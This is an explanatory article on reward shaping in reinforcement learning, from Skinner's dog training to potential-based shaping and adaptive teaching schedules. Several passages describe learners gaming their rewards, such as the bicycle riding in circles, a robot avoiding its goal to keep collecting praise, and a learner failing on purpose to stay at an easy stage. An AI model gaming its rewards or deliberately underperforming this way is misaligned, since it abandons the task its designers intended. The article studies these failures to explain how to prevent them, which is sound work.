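# Reward shaping and how reward functions capture human teaching

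## Rewards, returns and the two meanings of shaping

Shaping means teaching a behaviour by rewarding steps towards it. Animal trainers, parents and schoolteachers all do it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its researchers borrowed the word "shaping" for a technique that has less in common with this kind of teaching than the name suggests.

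*Shaping*, a lecture by Parr (2024) for a course at Brown University, describes four stages of training a dog to fetch its owner's slippers. First the owner says "slippers" and gives the dog a treat for going into the closet. Later the dog must also go near the slippers to earn a treat, and after that it must pick them up. By the end, the owner gives a treat only when the dog brings the slippers.

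An owner who rewards only the finished errand might wait forever, as Parr points out. A dog acting at random may never stumble on the full sequence, and the owner has no good way of explaining it. In Tufts Your Dog's *Fido, Please Bring Me My Slippers*, Stephanie Borns-Weil, the head of the Tufts Animal Behavior Clinic, gives pet owners much the same advice about tricks with several steps.

### Skinner's rising standard

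The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave shaping its name, and he used it to mean reinforcing successively closer approximations to a target behaviour. A reinforcement is anything that comes right after a behaviour and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* traces the word's first appearance in print to *How to Teach Animals*, a short magazine article by Skinner from 1951. Skinner and two students had first tried the method by hand in 1943, when they taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill.

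The article explains how to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer needs a signal that the dog already connects with food, such as the click of a toy cricket, because a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect. If the dog sits still, the trainer clicks for any movement. After that the trainer clicks when the dog turns to the cupboard, then only when it moves nearer, and finally for movements that bring its nose close to the handle. Skinner thought five minutes was usually enough, even for a beginner. If the trainer holds out too long for the next step and the dog stops facing the cupboard, the article recommends going back to rewarding the dog for facing it.

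To teach a dog to hold its head high, the trainer sights a line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then picks a slightly higher line. According to Peterson, Skinner had never done this with a dog when the article came out. A sceptical writer for *LOOK* magazine brought him a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked that she run up the wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall, used the photographer's flash as the signal, and rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes. The training took twenty minutes. Peterson attributes the speed partly to luck, since Dalmatians jump a great deal and the stripes probably gave Agnes something to aim at. The episode shows that the method can work quickly, but it is little evidence of how quickly it works on the average dog.

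A reward plan like this, in which the standard for reward rises as the learner improves, is called an incremental schedule. Laboratories still use them. *Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD* rewarded rats for being near a lever, then for touching it, then for pushing it. By the third day, all of them were pressing it steadily.

Nobody has to intend such a schedule. Skinner describes a busy mother who ignores her child's quiet requests but answers when the child raises its voice. Once she gets used to that volume, she answers only louder calls, and so she gradually trains the child to be annoying. The volume she is used to sets the standard, as the line on the wall does for the dog.

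### The errand as a calculation

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to do the dog's job. The standard way to describe the task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the robot can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a discount factor, and a rule for where each attempt starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

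The reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Here it can give 10 points for delivering the slippers and 0 for everything else. The robot starts in the hall. One step takes it into the closet, a second puts the slippers in its gripper, and a third delivers them.

The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

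r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that does the errand without detours has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from the hall. Its return from the closet is 9, because the delivery is one step closer.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task might go on forever, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. A learner with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning it picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores what follows. A myopic robot in the hall has no reason to enter the closet, since entering and staying put both give a reward of 0, so somebody would have to reward it for every useful step.

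A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose a half-trained robot always walks into the closet, but picks up the slippers only half the time. Once it has them, it always delivers them. Otherwise it gives up, and the attempt ends with no reward. The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The closet's value is 4.5, the average of 9 for delivering the slippers and 0 for giving up.

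Actions also have values: picking up the slippers is worth 9 and giving up is worth 0. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state. OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1* describes this as how much better the action is than one drawn at random from the current policy. Picking up the slippers has an advantage of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and giving up has an advantage of −4.5.

Once the robot has practised enough to pick up the slippers every time, the value of being in the closet rises to 9 and the advantage of picking them up falls to 9 − 9 = 0, although the reward function hasn't changed. An owner who praises a dog warmly the first few times it picks up the slippers, and stops once it does so every time, is giving feedback that behaves more like an advantage than a reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether people really teach this way, but the arithmetic shows that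 "how good was that?" can have two different numerical answers.

### What machine learning calls shaping

The robot faces the same difficulty as the dog. If it begins by acting at random, it may never deliver the slippers and never see its 10 points. Even if it does deliver them, it has to work out which of its many earlier actions deserve the credit. The engineer's remedy is to add a shaping reward, an extra reward on top of the task's own. In Parr's notation the new reward function is

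R′ = R + F

where R is the original reward and F is the extra one. F might pay 1 point for entering the closet and another for reaching the slippers. Some researchers use the term more loosely. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several learners at once, counts the outright replacement of R by F as shaping too, and warns that shaping may change the policy that comes out of training.

Researchers in the field openly trace the word "shaping" to animal training. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, presents reward shaping as the natural extension of Skinner's conditioning. Laud argues that feeding an animal as it approaches a lever works faster than waiting for it to press the lever by accident, and that a programmer can get the same effect by adding artificial rewards to the native ones. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping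 in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) still traces the technique to animal training and defines it as supplying supplemental rewards.

That takes over half of what Skinner described. The trainer does hand out rewards for early steps. But the trainer also stops handing them out, and nothing in R′ = R + F does that. The slipper owner withdraws the treat for entering the closet as soon as the dog has learned to enter. The engineer's robot goes on earning its point for entering on the thousandth attempt, and if it can leave and come back in, it may find a positive reward cycle, a loop that pays a little each time round, and never deliver anything. (Engineers can prevent this by deriving F from a potential function, a score for each state.)

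The second difference, which probably matters more, is that a trainer uses treats to change what a dog does, not to measure how well it does it. A slow dog that needs fifty repetitions at every stage will eat far more treats than a quick one, but that doesn't make it better at fetching slippers. In reinforcement learning, however, the learner works to increase the total reward, so a point that the engineer meant as a hint counts as much as a point for the job itself.

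In a footnote to *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone distinguish two meanings of "shaping". They use the word as Skinner did, to mean a person training a learner with signals of approval and disapproval. They note that other reinforcement learning researchers sometimes do the same, but more often reserve it for methods that combine a shaping signal with the environment's own reward.

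The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, because engineers can change a reward function during training. Parr doubts that they should constantly adjust rewards as a dog owner does, since this may be practical and even satisfying with a pet or a child but is not clearly either with a robot. Many current systems do have rewards that change as they learn, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the classical theory assumes a fixed shaping function.

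### What the teacher wants and what the learner maximises

Learning from rewards is harder when they come from a person. The obvious approach is to record the person's evaluative feedback (praise, blame or a score), treat it as a reward function, and let the learner maximise the return. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, distinguish two objectives that this approach conflates: the task objective, which is what the teacher wants done, and the learning objective, which is the quantity the learner maximises. The teacher decides the task objective, which the learner does not know. An engineer chooses the learning objective, including the discount factor, often before any teaching begins.

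In their example, a woman wants a robot to come to her. She rewards every action that fits with coming to her and no others. This is a sensible way to teach, but the robot's learning objective is to collect as much of her future reward as it can. If arriving ends the session, it also ends the rewards, so the robot may collect more by never reaching her.

Knox and Stone call a policy "MDP optimal" if it maximises the return in the Markov decision process, and "task optimal" if it does best at what the trainer wanted. The discount factor alone can make the two differ. When γ = 0.99, a loop that gives an average of half a point per step has a return of about 50 (0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.99)), compared with 10 for delivering the slippers.

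To see how much the two could differ, they used mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Nineteen people had earlier trained learners on it. Knox and Stone used each person's feedback to build a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward that person would give. They then ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on each of the 19 models at a range of discount factors, for 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each.

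With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and by the end of training the car was not reaching the top at all. Yet for every model it collected more predicted reward per attempt than it had with γ = 0, so the runs succeeded by the learning objective. The researchers examined five of the cars closely and found that each repeated much the same circuit until time ran out.

The result is weaker because the 19 people had originally taught myopic learners and may have fitted their feedback to a pupil that responds only to immediate reward. Knox and Stone raise this problem. In their second experiment, on a grid maze, people taught learners with the same discount factor, γ, as in the test, and performance still got worse as γ rose.

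Rewards may still be a good way to express goals. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote it from Richard Sutton and Michael Littman in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh. The hypothesis could be entirely true of the slipper owner, since ten points for a delivery and nothing for anything else may capture what the owner wants. But the treats the owner hands out during training need not be that signal, and adding them up need not give anything the owner cares about.

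A fixed reward function can capture only some parts of a teacher's practice. The hint that the closet is the right place to look seems easy to write down. The rising standard is harder, because the same action earns a treat one week and nothing the next. Skinner's advice about going back a step may be the hardest, because the trainer has to notice that the dog has lost something it could do a minute ago. A rule that assigns a number to each situation and action can't account for that loss unless the situation is defined to include the learner's history.

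## Adding hints to a reward without changing the best behaviour

An engineer can easily add a hint to a reward function, but a learner that maximises its return may collect the extra reward in a way the engineer didn't anticipate. The best-known example is a simulated bicycle from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how a program first learned to balance a bicycle. At every step, the program received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast each was changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average, a learner fell about 500 times before it could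 stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave the learner a second problem to solve at the same time, riding to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function did reward this behaviour.

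The bicycle earns a reward while it circles towards the goal and gets no penalty while it circles away. It finishes each lap where it started, with more reward than before, and can go round again. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward function was wrong. A loop like this is called a positive reward cycle, and people who train learners with praise create them too.

### A corridor with four cells

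The same thing can happen in a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 3. The learner starts in cell 0, the goal is cell 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose an engineer pays 1 point for every step forward and nothing for a step back. Leaving aside any reward for the goal itself, walking straight there gives a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

A learner that paces between cells 0 and 1 forever earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of

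1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Whether this does harm depends on the reward for the goal and the discount factor. If the goal is worth 10 points, it adds 8.1 to the walker's return after discounting, and the total of 10.81 is well above the return from pacing. If the goal is worth 1 point, the walker gets only 3.52 and pacing earns more. Pacing also earns more than reaching a 10-point goal if the discount factor is 0.99. To know that the bonus is safe, the engineer would have to compare every loop in the task with every way of finishing it.

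An obvious repair is to charge the learner for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, and pays the discounted change in that score as the shaping reward. For a step from s to s′ this is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so the four cells score −3, −2, −1 and 0.

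| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 to 3 (goal) | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 | −0.7 |
| staying in 0 | 0.9 × (−3) + 3 | 0.3 |

Walking to the goal now earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3.0 from shaping. Pacing between cells 0 and 1 earns 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57 per round trip, which adds up to 0.57 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 3.0 if it continues forever. Standing still forever also earns 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3.0. Only the goal's own reward separates these policies. If that reward is 10 points, walking to the goal beats pacing by 8.1 points, the same margin as without shaping.

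The round trip still shows a small profit, which may look like the bicycle's problem again. But the profit is harmless to a learner that maximises the discounted return, because no amount of pacing brings in more than the 3.0 that the walker gets anyway. (With γ = 1 the profit disappears and every loop earns exactly zero.)

### Why the best policy stays the same

It is no accident that all three totals come to 3.0. Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the first step pays γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second pays γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens to every state in the middle of the path, and the whole sum collapses, or telescopes, to

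γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero on a path that goes on forever, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. It is also zero in the corridor when the learner reaches the goal, where Φ is 0. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the learner started, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and a better policy stays better by the same margin. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route.

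Ng and colleagues proved the result through the values of actions, in a derivation that Klassen's slides set out line by line. Write Q\*(s, a) for the return that a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and does the best thing from then on. This equals the average, over the possible next states s′, of

R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This relation is the Bellman equation. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The right-hand side becomes the average of

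R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

The first three terms are the shaped reward, so the equation is now the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) as the value of each action. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

The same identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. Shaping also does not change advantages, because it subtracts Φ(s) from both the action's value and the state's value.

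*Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online notes, traces this result to work by Porteus in 1975, which predates the usual citation. It credits Ng and colleagues with re-establishing the result and adding a partial converse.

### Whether any other hint is safe

Conversely, potential-based shaping is the only safe kind of added reward for an engineer who knows nothing about the task's dynamics, meaning which actions lead to which states. Any other F changes the best policy in some task. Roughly, if F doesn't come from a potential, two routes from the same start collect different totals from it. Suppose the learner has to choose between those routes, and the one that gets less reward from F is slightly better by the task's own reward. Adding F can then make the worse route the one with the higher total.

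However, engineers usually know something about which moves are possible. They know that a robot in a maze can't teleport, for example, even if they don't know where the walls are. The 1999 proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues filled much of this gap by proving that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind when the engineer can rule out some moves, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions might lead to them.

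This result concerns what can be guaranteed in advance, and many other bonuses do no harm in particular tasks. For example, the 1-point bonus for stepping forward in the corridor does not come from a potential, yet with a 10-point goal and γ = 0.9 the best policy is still to walk to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Because different reward functions can have the same best policies, it is also hard to recover one true reward function from behaviour. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) proves that its method can preserve the best policies with shaping that no potential function could produce.

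Common-sense repairs may still fall outside the guarantee. If the engineer gives a milestone bonus only once, the agent can't loop back to collect it again. But the bonus can still change which route is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out in discussing reward functions written by language models. Small bonuses at every step are riskier, because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

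### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value, Q(s, a), for every action in every state. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

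Here r is the reward the agent just received, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error in the square brackets it corrects in each update.

Two learners go through the same experiences. The first gets the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at 0. The second gets no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. When both take their first step from cell 0 to cell 1 of the corridor, the first learner's error is 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2. The second gets no reward for the step, but its estimates start at −3 for cell 0 and −2 for cell 1, so its error is also 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2.

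Both learners make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) in every state, and every later correction matches too. Most rules for choosing an action depend only on how the estimates within a state compare with each other. Adding the same Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change that comparison, so under these rules the two learners also choose actions in the same way.

Potential-based shaping therefore changes the learner's starting point without changing which behaviour is best. The potential serves as a first guess at the value of each state, which experience then corrects. Unlike a trainer's treats, the shaping rewards never stop, but they no longer affect what the learner does once its value estimates are accurate.

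Wiewiora concluded that anyone who stores values in a table might as well set the starting values and skip the shaping rewards. A neural network has no table to fill in, so setting its starting values is harder and shaping remains useful.

The equivalence also shows how a bad potential can slow learning. If the estimates start below the true values, the time a learner needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the task involves no randomness, the time is only polynomial. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same in both cases, but a learner that takes exponential time may never get near it.

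### How an attempt ends

When an attempt ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not be zero, and it depends on where the learner ended up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from a state whose potential is 0. The first exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first gives a total reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the exit with no task reward has the higher total whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

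Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in the state where an attempt ends, even if a time limit ended it. The last step then subtracts the potential the learner has built up, which restores the guarantee that the hints don't change the best behaviour.

When potentials are negative, as they are in the corridor, this rule can make ending an attempt early look attractive to a new learner. Suppose cell 0 has a trapdoor that ends the attempt with no task reward. Stepping into it gives 0 + 3 = 3 points of shaping reward, compared with 1.2 for a step towards the goal. Every route gives the same 3.0 points of shaping reward over the whole attempt, so the trapdoor is never the best choice if the goal is worth anything. But the trapdoor gives all 3 points at once, and a learner that has never reached the goal has no evidence yet that walking on is better.

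Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how shaping affects behaviour during training. They trained learners to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The learners saw only a 7-by-7 area around them, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt. Over the first 500,000 training steps, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% when the shaping used a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal. In a simulation these failures only waste time, but similar failures might destroy a physical robot.

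### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using a potential close to V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. With a 10-point goal, the corridor's first three cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10, and the goal, where the attempt ends, has 0. If the engineer uses these values as the potential, every step forward has a total shaped reward of exactly 0. The last step gets 10 for the goal and loses 10 in potential. Stepping back from cell 1 gets 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The learner no longer has to look ahead, since the best action in each cell is the one with the highest immediate reward. Each action's shaped reward equals its advantage under the best policy.

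An engineer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so in practice people guess it. For a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues roughly estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as their guess. In another grid, where the learner had to pick up flags in order, they estimated the remaining time from the number of flags already collected. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to make the guess. The guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong or the potential changes during training.

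Even using V\* as the potential may not be enough for fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this potential to Q-learners on a 25-by-25 grid. Learners whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action, even the best one, turns out worse than its estimate, so the learner has to try them all. When they start at −1, the learner may settle for a poor action because its result is better than the estimate. Learners that started at 0 improved quickly, though they took much longer to become reliable.

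Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in the final states can correct such a mismatch without changing the starting estimates. The constant is subtracted from the reward when the attempt ends, so it may make all endings look attractive or all look bad.

The shaping formula can also penalise a learner for making progress. With γ = 0.9, a step that raises the potential from 9 to 9.5 has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. If the potential varies continuously, the shaping reward will sometimes have the wrong sign for small changes like this one.

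### What shaping gains in practice

Early experiments, mostly on grids and other small problems, tended to find that potential-based shaping made learning much faster. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested it on a larger problem, teaching a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run. Their basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and similar matters, and they added hints about keeping the body upright, holding it 0.6 metres off the ground and moving the legs symmetrically. One group of learners got these hints as direct rewards for being in a good posture at every step, while another got them in potential-based form, which rewards improving the posture.

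The potential-based group learned only slightly faster, but its results were more consistent. Over ten runs, the variance in final performance was 0.946, compared with 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no hints. The researchers then varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct rewards were weighted heavily, the robot kept to the prescribed posture and ran worse, particularly when the hint was to stay upright, because a running body naturally sways. Performance was far less sensitive to the weights of the potential-based hints, which made them much easier to tune.

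The benchmark did not test the theorem exactly. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the learner. The potentials then no longer cancel completely. Besides the usual constant, they leave a direct reward of (1 − 0.99)Φ, or a hundredth of the potential, for each state the robot reaches. This reward is small enough to explain why even a tenfold weight did little damage.

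Later results on learning speed are more mixed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the exact formula in grid experiments to compare two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. They scored each run by its average success rate over training. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential scored 0.84, compared with 0.56 for no shaping and 0.45 for straight-line distance, which can reward moves toward the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant, but it was clearer when they repeated the test with a smaller 5-by-5 view.

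They also deliberately repeated the mistake from the bicycle example by giving a bonus for moving closer to the goal with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 learners given this bonus learned either task. On the easier task, which had a wall in place of the lava, all ten learners without any shaping had succeeded, so the bonus caused the failures there.

But potential-based shaping also hurt learning on the easier task. With the 5-by-5 view, every unshaped learner succeeded, while three of the ten with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. In those three runs, an attempt that ran out of time collected more raw reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The theorem allows this because it concerns the discounted return, not the raw total, and standing still under a negative potential earns a little reward at every step. The algorithm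 in these experiments learns from short stretches of rescaled rewards, which may hide the fact that the shaping rewards cancel out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also lists reward rescaling among the features of modern systems that bear on whether the guarantees hold.

To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to penalize standing still. Two of ten learners still failed, so the earlier reward for standing still can't be the whole cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar don't identify what else contributes.

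## Rewards that change as the learner improves

An engineer can leave a potential-based shaping reward in place permanently, whereas a dog owner keeps changing what earns a treat as the dog learns. An engineer who wants to teach a machine this way must first specify what the owner does.

### The trainer's procedure

The trainer estimates how often the learner meets the current standard. When the rate is high enough, the trainer picks a slightly harder standard, rewards only what meets it, and restarts the estimate. Krueger (2011), in *Sequential learning in the form of shaping*, cites a 1980 experiment in which Eckerman and colleagues taught pigeons to peck inside a small target by gradually shrinking the area that earned a reward. *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* uses a similar schedule for a simulated learner that must correct its aim. The target starts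 large and shrinks when the running average of the learner's rewards levels off.

Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) wrote the procedure as an algorithm in *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*. A simulated student has to perform N actions in the right order, and any mistake ends the attempt. At level k, the teacher rewards the student for getting the first k actions right. The teacher tracks the student's average success rate, giving recent attempts more weight, and raises k by one when the average passes a threshold. In the slippers example, level 1 would be entering the closet, level 2 picking up the slippers and level 3 delivering them.

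Suppose an untrained student has a 15% chance of choosing correctly at each step. It would complete a ten-step sequence about six times in a billion attempts, so rewarding only the full sequence would teach it nothing. With the schedule, it has to discover only one new action at a time.

### Why a fixed reward function can't do the same

A fixed reward function of state and action gives the same reward every time the robot steps from the hall into the closet. The engineer can set that reward to 0 and give no hint, or set it to 1 and keep giving the hint however much the robot improves.

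The engineer might try paying for all the steps at once, with 1 point for entering the closet, 1 for picking up the slippers and 10 for delivering them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that does the errand has a return of

1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 10 ≈ 11.8

A robot that walks in and out of the closet forever gets 1 point every second step, for a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50. Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer, where a reward for getting the ball produces a player that vibrates against it and never tries to score.

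The solution is to add the stage of training to the state. Entering the closet at stage 1 earns 1 point, and entering it at stage 2 earns 0. The reward function is then fixed again, even though the robot's reward for entering the closet changes over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Fouad Bahrpeyma, emphasizes this distinction. It calls shaping dynamic only if somebody or something revises the rule itself after learning has begun. A fixed rule that takes the current step of a plan as an input counts as static shaping on a larger set of states.

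If the robot keeps its value estimates in a table, four stages need four times as many entries, and what it learned about the closet at stage 1 doesn't fill in the entries for stage 2. This loses the main benefit of shaping, unless the engineer lets the robot use what it learned at one stage in the others. The engineer can instead hide the stage from the robot, but then its rewards change for no reason that it can observe, roughly as they do for the dog.

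Adding the stage can also create a bad incentive. Suppose a success earns 1 point at every stage, but takes one step at stage 1 and three steps at the end of training. A robot that maximised its reward over all of training would fail just often enough to stay at stage 1. Most learning algorithms avoid the problem because they add up rewards only within a single attempt, and the stage doesn't change during an attempt.

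A stage number is also a crude summary of what a learner can do. A neural network's competence is fully described by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) built a teacher that is a reinforcement learner, and in principle its state is the student's parameters. They found the parameters too numerous and unstructured to learn from directly, so their teacher instead receives a compressed record of the student's outputs on a sample of inputs.

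### What small steps gain and how they fail

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, studied shaping as a way for a teacher to break a task into parts that are easier to learn. Krueger's later thesis describes the work at length. In their task, the learner sees a stream of digits and letters and has to answer "left" or "right" after each one. If the last digit was a 1, the answer is "right" for an X that comes straight after an A. If the last digit was a 2, it is "right" for a Y straight after a B. The answer to everything else is "left". The learner therefore has to remember the digit for a long time while tracking pairs of letters.

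Krueger used long short-term memory networks, whose memory cells have adjustable gates that control what the network stores, keeps and uses. Krueger trained some networks on the whole task from the start and others on a series of simpler tasks that each contained part of its structure. The series cut learning time substantially, but only with an addition that Krueger calls resource allocation, which kept new lessons from interfering with old ones. In early tests with people, the same series improved average final performance.

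The network received the correct answer after every symbol, so it never lacked feedback. Its gain must have come from the order of the lessons. Small steps can therefore help even when the learner doesn't need them to find its first reward.

Raising the standard can also make the learner lose what it already knows. When the teacher in Tong and colleagues' study moves a student from five actions to six, the student usually does the first five correctly and gets the sixth wrong. Those five correct actions no longer earn a reward, so the student's estimate for the fifth action falls, then its estimate for the fourth, and so on back to the first. Psychologists call this loss of an unrewarded behaviour extinction. The student recovers if it finds the sixth action quickly. When its chance of guessing a new action was below about 15%, extinction outpaced learning and the student stopped making progress.

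Tong and colleagues then looked for a better teacher. They used a planning algorithm that estimates the student's hidden abilities from its successes and failures and searches for the best next assignment. Its teaching plan repeatedly went back to easier levels. From this they derived a simple rule with three parts:

- If the success rate is high, raise the level.
- If it is low but still rising, stay at the same level.
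- If it is falling, go down a level.

This is close to Skinner's advice to go back to rewarding the dog for facing the cupboard. The adaptive teacher did about as well as the planning algorithm wherever both could be run, and it still worked when the student's chance of guessing a new action was well below 15%. It also trained neural networks to follow long, broken scent trails. Networks trained without a schedule never learned to do this in the time allowed. The incremental teacher eventually succeeded on the trails too, but its students forgot more during training.

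All of these students were simulated, but the researchers point out that experimenters who train mice to run through virtual corridors often return confused animals to an earlier stage, and that this training can take months.

### Changing the hints but not the goal

The teacher changed the task in both of these studies, but engineers more often keep the task and change the reward. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a household robot whose engineers may adjust the reward function as they move it from simulation to practice rooms and then to real homes.

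The simplest way to withdraw a hint is to multiply it by a weight that shrinks to zero:

R′ = R + wF

Only the task's own reward is left at the end of training, but the best policy may change during training. In the slippers example, suppose the bonuses for the closet and for picking up the slippers are multiplied by w. Walking in and out of the closet is then better than doing the errand until w drops to about 0.2. The robot may learn a habit early in training that it later has to unlearn. If it has stopped exploring by then, it may never find out that doing the errand has become better.

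A weight that shrinks on a timetable also doesn't depend on how well the learner is doing. Bahrpeyma separates such timetables from methods that respond to measured performance, such as Reward Training Wheels (2025). In that method, which has no formal guarantee, a teacher program adjusts the weights of extra rewards to suit the learner's ability.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, found a way to keep the guarantee while the hints change. They let the potential depend on time:

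F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the learner arrived in state s, and t′ is the time it arrives in the next state, s′. The shaping reward subtracts the potential that s had at time t, even if that potential has changed since.

Suppose the closet has a potential of 5 and γ is 0.9. Entering it earns the robot 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points from the closet's potential. While the robot is inside, the engineer lowers that potential to 2. Leaving still subtracts the original 5 points, or 4.5 after discounting, which cancels the gain from entering. If leaving subtracted only 2 points, or 1.8 after discounting, the robot would keep 2.7 points. When leaving a state always subtracts the potential used on entry, everything cancels except the potential of the first state, so the best policy stays the best, as it does with a fixed potential.

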